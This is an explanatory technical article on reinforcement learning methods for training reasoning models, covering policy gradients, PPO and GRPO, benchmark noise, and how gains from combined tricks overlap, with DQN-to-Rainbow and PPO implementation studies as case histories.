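# Reinforcement learning algorithms for reasoning models, from PPO to GRPO and its variants

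## How a language model is trained by trial and reward, and what shrinking gains would mean

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and reward. Laboratories use it to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI brought the approach to wide attention in 2024 with o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1 in January 2025 and published its training method.

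Current algorithms descend from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method that needs less computation because it drops one of PPO's networks. Researchers have since published many changes to GRPO, most with a reported improvement. If those improvements added up, the total would be very large. Some definitions are needed before asking whether they do add up, and whether the newer ones are smaller because the easy ideas have already been found.

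### From text to reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put this into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The usual symbol for it is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. One complete answer $y$ to a problem $x$, sampled in this way, is a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

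$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each rollout then needs a score. For reasoning models, this is usually a verifiable reward, which is a score produced by an automatic check. Lambert gives two examples in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. When asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. When asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, it gets a reward of 1 if the code passes tests such as `fib(10) == 55`. A request to explain opportunity cost has no such check, so for requests like this laboratories use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, produces the score.

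A verifiable reward is unambiguous but provides little information. It is given only once, at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and doesn't indicate which tokens mattered. If only the final number is checked, a correct answer also gets full reward even when the working is wrong.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward. For one problem this is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward:

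$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

To improve $J$, the software needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. No computer can carry out that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. An identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, turns it into an average that sampling can estimate:

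$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ splits into one term per token. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some rollouts, computes the direction that would make each one's tokens more likely, multiplies it by that rollout's reward, and averages the results. Every algorithm in the GRPO line is a modification of REINFORCE. The derivation never differentiates the reward, so a pass or fail result from a unit test can serve as the reward.

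The estimate is right on average but noisy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the noise to the small number of rollouts behind each update, and notes that it is worse where rewards are sparse. The standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the answer under evaluation. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

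$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A toy case shows what happens to the noise. A policy has one adjustable parameter and answers a certain problem correctly half the time. Under the usual logistic set-up, a small increase in the parameter raises the log-probability of a right answer at rate ½ and lowers that of a wrong answer at the same rate. The true gradient is ¼. In this example, two of four sampled answers are right.

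| Answer | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Contribution without baseline | Contribution with baseline ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | +½ | ½ | ¼ |
| 2 (right) | 1 | +½ | ½ | ¼ |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −½ | 0 | ¼ |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Average | | | ¼ | ¼ |

Both columns average ¼. Without the baseline, the estimate ranges from 0 when all four answers are wrong to ½ when all four are right. With the baseline, every possible draw gives ¼. The noise vanishes completely only because right and wrong answers are equally likely here. The average reward is not always the best baseline. In this one-parameter model, subtracting it at a success rate of three in four would double the standard deviation of the estimate. In models with many parameters, using the average reward is a good rule of thumb.

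The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Much of the later work concerns how to compute the baseline. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward. Strictly, an answer's baseline should not include its own reward, and Lambert describes a variant of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. With the four rewards above, this gives advantages of plus or minus ⅔, compared with plus or minus ½ when the full group average is subtracted. For a given group size, the two methods' advantages always differ by the same factor, so the direction of the update is the same. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, both methods give every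 answer an advantage of zero, and the group provides no learning signal.

### Reusing samples and keeping variety

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so most recipes take several update steps on each batch. After the first step, the current policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. The importance ratio corrects for this by dividing a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 at sampling to 0.30 now, its ratio is 1.5, which multiplies its contribution to the update by 1.5. When ratios stray far from 1, a few tokens can dominate an update and ruin the model. PPO therefore clips the ratio to limit its effect outside a narrow band, and many GRPO variants differ in what they clip and where.

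Training also tends to make the model's outputs less varied. Entropy measures this variety as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits; if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Rewarding what already works pushes the policy from the first case towards the second. Researchers call it entropy collapse when this goes so far that the rollouts in a group are nearly identical, the advantages go to zero, and the model stops finding solutions it was not already likely to produce.

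### Scores

The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. Its companion, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. They sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers contains at least one of them:

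$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Treating ¼ as the true success rate instead gives 1 − (¾)², about 44%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

The code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 70.2% within a hundred (pass@100). The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, also depended on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help only if they differ. A training method can therefore raise pass@1 just by making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while pass@100 stays the same or falls. Judging whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or sharpens old ones depends largely on comparing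 these two scores.

The most common benchmark in this literature is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two three-hour versions a year with 15 questions each, which gives researchers 30 new problems annually. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can check it easily. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly, and the top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, now archived as saturated, is 98.13%, from April 2026. However, papers on algorithms mostly train smaller models, which have still had room to improve on the exam.

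Each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points, so a reported gain of three points on a single run amounts to about one more problem solved. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), from a UK government collection of benchmark code, lists a standard error of 9.1 points for a model that scored 40% and 7.9 points for one that scored 77%. Vals AI ran every model eight times on each year's problems and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the variation due to random sampling of the model's answers, but not the variation due to which 30 problems the examiners set.

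### Three ways for a trick to help

A change to a recipe (a "trick") can improve the score at a fixed training budget, reach the same score with less compute, or raise the ceiling, which is the score the recipe would approach if training continued indefinitely. Most papers report the score at a fixed budget, where a gain can come from more efficient use of compute, a higher ceiling, or both.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate them by fitting an S-shaped curve to the score $R$ as compute $C$ grows:

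$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. To see why the separation matters, suppose a plain recipe starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1$. One trick halves the midpoint. Another raises the ceiling to 70% but doubles the midpoint.

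| Compute (GPU-hours) | Plain recipe | Midpoint halved | Ceiling raised, midpoint doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 59.8% | 69.0% |

A laboratory that tested both tricks at 1,000 GPU-hours would adopt the one that halves the midpoint and discard the one that adds more than nine points at full scale. Khatri and colleagues found methods that looked better at small compute budgets but worse when their results were extrapolated to large ones.

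In the middle column, the trick's advantage over the plain recipe falls from 6.7 points to 0.2, even though it always reaches a given score with half the compute. Gains in points shrink as scores approach their limit, however good the ideas are. The fact that later tricks add fewer points is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the ideas unless we also know how close the scores were to that limit.

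### Why gains do not simply add

Suppose trick A alone adds 5 points to a plain recipe and trick B alone adds 4. If the gains were additive, the two together would add 9. If they add only 6, the most likely reason is that the tricks overlap. For example, both may keep entropy up, so once one has done so, the other has less to fix.

The measured value of trick A depends on which other tricks the recipe already includes. An add-one test adds A to the plain recipe, which gains 5 points. A leave-one-out test removes A from the recipe that contains both tricks and retrains, which loses only 2 points because B alone still gives 4 of the 6. For B, the gain is 4 and the loss is 1. Both results are correct, but the add-one result is useful to someone with a bare recipe, while the leave-one-out result is useful to someone who already has everything else.

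Each test can also mislead in its own way. If two tricks are exact substitutes, each worth 5 points alone and 5 together, leave-one-out tests will measure no gain from either, and a researcher who then deleted both would lose all 5 points. An add-one test will miss a trick that does nothing alone but may keep a more aggressive recipe from collapsing. Averaging each trick's gain over every order in which the tricks could be added credits A with 3.5 points and B with 2.5, which do sum to 6. But this requires a training run for every combination, or 1,024 runs for ten tricks. Khatri and colleagues instead tried changes one at a time on a simple recipe, combined the best choices, and then removed them one at a time. Each leave-one-out run used 16,000 GPU-hours, and each of the earlier runs used about a quarter of that.

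The field's history is hard to interpret because the benefits of different tricks overlap. A new trick tested against a recipe that already includes earlier ones will show a smaller gain than it would have shown two years before. If it is tested against plain GRPO, it will show a large gain, but nobody already using a modern recipe would get that gain by adding it.

### Fishing out

Growth economists have long asked whether new ideas get harder to find as more are discovered. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the output of new ideas as $\dot{A} = \nu L A^{\varphi}$, where $A$ is now the stock of existing ideas, $L$ the number of researchers and $\nu$ a constant. If $\varphi$ is positive, past discoveries make each researcher more productive, an effect called standing on shoulders. If $\varphi$ is negative, each researcher finds less as the stock grows, because the obvious ideas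 are found first. At $\varphi = -1$, for example, doubling the stock halves each researcher's output. The negative case is known as fishing-out, and Jones compares it to a pond with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) offers a mechanism for fishing-out, in which researchers draw techniques at random and a draw counts only if it beats the best so far. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) explains that the distribution of undiscovered techniques stays fixed while the standard to beat keeps rising. On average, the first ten draws yield about three records, the next ninety a little over two, and the next nine hundred also a little over two. In Kortum's model, each improvement is on average the same percentage gain over the last, but takes longer to find. Fishing-out can therefore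 occur without any decline in the size of each success, and a tally of reported gains would not reveal it.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known measurements of research productivity. It treats growth as the number of researchers times research productivity, and finds that productivity is falling in almost every area it examines. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

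A steep fall in research productivity does not necessarily mean that a field is running out of ideas. Bloom and colleagues estimate how strongly research productivity declines for each proportional advance, and they get 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. In Jones's notation, these correspond to a $\varphi$ of 0.8 and −2.4. The positive value for chips means that earlier discoveries still helped researchers make new ones. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because so many people were pushing the technology so far. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined. Returns can also fall within one line of work while new lines open, as electric power followed steam, though Bloom and colleagues find a decline in the aggregate as well.

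Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how steeply the gains from further research shrink, because laboratories are quickly adding research effort, some of it from AI systems themselves. Progress stays steady if better training methods become harder to find as fast as research effort grows, and speeds up if the difficulty grows more slowly than the effort.

Economists still disagree about the evidence, and much of the disagreement is over what to count. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a 45-year panel of US firms in which patents per unit of research spending have risen, contrary to the pattern that Kortum set out to explain. Bloom and colleagues had measured ideas by the growth they produce, and conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. Measures of progress in reasoning models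 could diverge in the same way, if published tricks per researcher keep rising while the compute each trick saves falls.

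## 2013 to 2021: improvements to DQN and their combination in Rainbow

Before language models learned to reason, researchers had already developed a series of improvements to an earlier algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), combined them and tested what each still added. The AI laboratory DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013, and researchers tested it and its improvements on video games for the Atari 2600 console. In 2017, a DeepMind team combined six of the improvements in a program called Rainbow.

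### DQN and six repairs

DQN learns to predict the value of actions and has no separate policy to adjust. From the last four screen images, which make up the state $s$, a neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every joystick action $a$. This is the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per step. The program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in order to explore. Each step yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, from which the software computes a target:

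$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a')$$

Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. Here $Q_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the network that DQN refreshes only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every update. DQN also keeps the last million steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, using each step about eight times.

Double Q-learning reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so the maximum averages 0.5. In double Q-learning, the current network chooses the action and the old copy estimates its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, that estimate would average 0. In practice the errors are related, so some bias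 remains.

DQN replays all stored steps equally often, including those it already predicts well. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) made the chance of replaying a step depend on its last prediction error $\delta$, the gap between $y$ and $Q(s,a)$. In one version the chance is proportional to $|\delta|^{0.6}$, so a step with ten times the error is replayed about four times as often. Importance weights correct for the uneven sampling. The method beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games.

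In the driving game Enduro, steering matters only when another car is close, yet DQN has to learn a separate value for every action in every state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) splits the network's upper layers into two streams, one estimating the value of the state and the other the advantage of each action. The network subtracts the average advantage from each action's advantage, then adds the state's value to get the value of that action. In a small maze with five actions, the split made no difference to learning speed. When redundant actions brought the total to ten or twenty, the duelling network learned faster.

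Multi-step returns speed up the spread of information about rewards. DQN's target is one real reward plus an estimate of later rewards, so the effect of a reward moves back to earlier states one step at a time. A multi-step target adds up the real rewards of the next $n$ steps before adding an estimate, but this makes the target noisier.

Distributional learning replaces the expected return with a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and +10. DQN gives the same value to an action that always returns 0 and one that returns +10 or −10 with equal chance, while a distributional network can distinguish them. DQN explores by making occasional random moves, which rarely produce the long sequence of correct moves needed to reach the first reward in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge. Noisy networks instead add random noise to the network's weights, and training can reduce this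 noise in some situations and keep it in others.

### Adding up the gains

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (*Rainbow*, 2017) trained the combined program on 57 games, using the same settings and 200 million frames for each. They scaled each game's score so that random play gets 0% and a human expert 100%, then took the median across games, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. Rainbow reached DQN's final score after 7 million frames, and within 44 million it had passed every published variant in the comparison. The table gives the final medians when each game starts with a random number of idle moves.

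| Program | Extensions it contains | Median score | Gain over DQN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 79% | |
| Double DQN | double | 117% | 38 |
| Prioritised double DQN | prioritised, double | 140% | 61 |
| Duelling double DQN | duelling, double | 151% | 72 |
| Noisy DQN | noisy | 118% | 39 |
| Distributional DQN | distributional | 164% | 85 |
| Rainbow | all six | 223% | 144 |

The five separate gains add up to 219 points when prioritised replay (23 points) and duelling (34) are measured against double DQN. Rainbow gained about two thirds as much. Measuring every program against DQN raises the sum to 295, about twice Rainbow's gain, but counts double Q-learning three times, because the prioritised and duelling programs both include it. The true gap between the combined gains and Rainbow's is probably larger than 219 points implies, because that sum omits multi-step returns, which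 the table doesn't show added to DQN alone. Hessel and colleagues also tested the programs from starting positions taken from human play. In that test, the sum calculated against the same baselines is 158 points, and Rainbow gained 85.

Adding median gains is imprecise because the median game can differ from one program to the next, so the medians might not add up even if the gains did within every game. The shortfall is still large enough that overlap between the tricks is the natural explanation, and the removal tests support it.

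Hessel and colleagues removed each of Rainbow's six components in turn. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns hurt performance most, and full Rainbow beat both of these reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect. The version without it showed no visible difference from full Rainbow for the first 40 million frames, then fell behind, mainly on games where it already played at or above human level. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score, with large losses on several games and small gains on others.

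Removing either duelling networks or double Q-learning barely changed Rainbow's median score, although double Q-learning alone had raised DQN's score by 38 points. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's distributional network reduced the need for double Q-learning. The network can't represent returns above +10, and actual returns were often higher, so it tended to underestimate them. This may have suppressed the overestimates that double Q-learning corrects. Hessel and colleagues did not remove components in pairs, so their results cannot show whether duelling and double Q-learning were both dispensable or each partly compensated for the other's absence.

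### Other environments and a stronger baseline

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated that producing the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours, assuming five days per game and five runs of each. At that rate, testing all 64 subsets of the six extensions would take more than two million GPU-hours. To use less compute, they worked with four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five miniature Atari games. They added each extension to DQN and removed each from Rainbow. They ran every experiment on the control problems 100 times because ten runs had given inconclusive results.

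The full combination was again the best overall choice, but the value of each part depended on the task, so a ranking of the parts on one benchmark is a poor guide to their ranking on another. Distributional learning seemed necessary for good results on a spacecraft-landing task, but adding it alone to DQN could worsen results on a pendulum task and on the miniature version of Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as on the miniature Seaquest. Noisy networks tended to help on the two control problems with sparse rewards, where exploration is hard.

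Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that DQN had been a weak baseline. The original version used RMSProp as its optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, and a loss function that limits the influence of large errors. With the newer optimiser Adam and a plain squared-error loss, DQN did much better on all the small tasks and sometimes beat full Rainbow. The same change helped on most of 60 full Atari games. Rainbow used Adam, so part of its 144-point gain over DQN may have come from the optimiser. This problem does not affect the removal tests, because every reduced version kept Rainbow's optimiser.

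### Did progress slow after Rainbow?

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured how many frames the best published method needed to reach a fixed score. The number needed to match DQN's score halved about every 11 months. For the scores of three later variants, the estimated halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months.

The record on this measure was set in 2018, and Dorner found no improvement on the full set of games in 2020. Efficiency had also hardly improved in 2016. Dorner suggests that researchers had made most of the easy gains in 2015 and needed a breakthrough to open up "a new set of low-hanging fruit". Distributional learning provided that breakthrough in 2017, and variants and combinations, including Rainbow, soon followed.

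The evidence for a second pause is weak. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, reached a median of 731% in 2019 with the same 200 million frames, more than three times Rainbow's score. Dorner had to leave it out of the efficiency estimates because no training curve was available. The estimates also change greatly with the method. For the hardest target, the doubling time is 18 months by the main method, about one month if only record-setting results count, and 43 months if the calculation assumes the old record stood until August 2020.

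Meanwhile, many researchers had changed their goals. Some ran many copies of a game in parallel, and the largest training runs grew from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. The record median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million, so Dorner attributes roughly half the progress to extra data. Others tried to beat humans on all 57 games, but the median score hardly measures progress toward that goal. Still others worked with very little data, and they improved Rainbow's data efficiency more than tenfold without any new idea by retuning its settings, mainly to make more updates per frame.

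### Larger networks

Research on learning from little data soon produced some of the largest gains. The Atari 100K benchmark allows about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Its usual score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all results, where 1.0 is human level. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of the successive programs that led to its own, BBF.

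| Program | Main change | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-efficient Rainbow | retuned settings | 0.18 | |
| DrQ(ε) | altered copies of the screen images | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| SPR | extra task of predicting future states | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| SR-SPR | periodic partial resets of the network | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| BBF | much larger network, with supporting changes | 1.05 | 0.41 |

The last two steps were the biggest. BBF needed about as much computation as SR-SPR. Its designers had tuned it on the benchmark's 26 games, so they also tested the effect of removing components on 29 other Atari games. Most of the components helped even more on those games.

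When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network in SR-SPR, its score collapsed. The larger network helped only when combined with stronger resets, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and a multi-step target that shrinks from ten steps to three. Yet the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient and puts duelling and distributional learning last. BBF dropped noisy networks with no significant loss in performance, which saved a great deal of computation.

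*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern at 200 million frames. It added six newer components to Rainbow and raised the interquartile mean on 60 games from 1.9 to 7.4, with about 12 hours of training per game on a desktop computer. The largest effect again came from the network, a deeper design called Impala. On a five-game subset, Rainbow with only this network added scored 6.3, against 7.7 for the full combination. Two of the six components lowered the score, but Clark and colleagues kept them because they reduced the computation needed for training.

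DQN and its variants up to Rainbow had nearly all used the same small image-processing network with three convolutional layers. The later gains therefore came largely from changing the network, which the six improvements had left alone. Further improvements to the learning rule may well have been bringing smaller gains, but we cannot tell from these results, because the later programs changed the network, the settings and the learning rule together.

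Some of the original fixes also became unnecessary. *Beyond The Rainbow* uses a target that averages over actions instead of taking the best one, so double Q-learning has no maximum to correct. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, dropped double Q-learning for a different reason. They trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their estimates, which already reduces overestimation, and they judged that a second correction would do more harm than good. The ensemble raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 with the same amount of play but about eight times the computation. Both scores come from runs with two updates per step of play. Schwarzer and colleagues had reached 1.05 with a single copy by making eight updates per step, so the ensemble was probably not the way to get that improvement with the least computation.

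## 2017 to 2022: PPO and the details its results depended on

OpenAI published PPO in 2017. Unlike DQN and its descendants, PPO adjusts a policy directly. It became the usual method for training language models on human preferences, and GRPO later kept its central formula. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups investigated which parts of PPO and its rivals produced their scores, and traced much of the performance to settings that the original papers barely mentioned.

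### The clipped objective

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's 2015 predecessor, uses a constraint to keep the policy close to the one that sampled the batch. It maximises the average of importance ratio times advantage, but keeps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies below a set limit. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Enforcing the limit takes expensive calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler objective:

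$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio and $A_t$ is the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. The table gives an example for a token that had probability 0.20 when it was sampled.

| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Gradient |
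|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | active |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | active |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | active |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | active |

In the two rows marked zero, the smaller term is a constant, so its gradient is zero. This happens only when the token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. If a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the gradient is not zero and can correct the mistake. The limits are relative to the token's old probability, so a token that started at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. DAPO later raised the upper limit.

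Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because the policy trained on one task scored far below a random one. On 49 Atari games, the ranking depended on the measure. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, and ACER, a more complicated method, had the highest in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

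### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

PPO's critic predicts the remaining reward $V(s)$ from each state. The difference between successive predictions, plus any reward received in between, indicates whether an action improved matters:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up these differences with shrinking weights:

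$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer that earns a reward of 1 at the end, and $\gamma = 1$. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.8 before the third.

| Token | Prediction before it | $\delta$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
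| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Errors in the critic do not bias the resulting gradient, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the answer. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends only on the next prediction. This is much less noisy, but the first token gets a negative advantage in a correct answer, which is appropriate only if the token really lowered the chance of success, as the critic predicted. Values in between trade bias against noise. A common choice is 0.95, which gives a difference 100 tokens later a weight of only 0.6%. The final reward therefore affects the advantages of early tokens in a long answer almost entirely through the critic.

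The critic learns by regression towards improved estimates of the reward. The full PPO objective subtracts the critic's squared error from $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ and can add an entropy bonus. In each round, PPO collects a new batch, computes the advantages, and makes several passes over the data in minibatches.

### Training on human preferences

Early systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback relied mostly on PPO, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a recent comparison of PPO with GRPO. A reward model scores the finished answer, and the software adds a penalty at every token for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives the reward for each token as

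$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with the reward model's score added at the last token. Averaged over sampled tokens, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference model, hence the name KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that has risen from probability 0.20 in the reference model to 0.30 now costs about 0.02. The penalty and the clip limit different kinds of movement. The clip restrains each token relative to the policy that sampled the current batch, and it starts again with every batch. The KL penalty restrains the total drift since training began, so that the policy does not wander into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

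This setup can require holding four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters, Lambert estimates that the weights take about 14 GB per model, or 56 GB in all, excluding gradients and optimiser state. The critic also needs good initial weights, often copied from the reward model, because poor early predictions make the advantages noisy.

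### Seeds and codebases

Most studies of PPO's reliability used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to move bodies such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged "half cheetah". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value deserves little weight, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs in half and some split will nearly always show a large gap. But a researcher with five runs of an old method and five of a new one could easily have published such a gap as progress. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues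 reviewed used more than five seeds.

Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. The lowest score came from the OpenAI code that produced the TRPO results in the PPO paper. OpenAI's PPO scored 2,201 on the same task, more than ten times as much as that code but within the margin of error of the best TRPO implementation. On Hopper, OpenAI's TRPO code scored highest of the three. A larger policy network cut PPO's score on Hopper from 2,790 to 61 but slightly raised the score of the original TRPO code.

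### PPO and TRPO with the same details

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine "code-level optimizations" in OpenAI's PPO software that the PPO paper had omitted or mentioned only in passing. These include dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalising the policy's inputs and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

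| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

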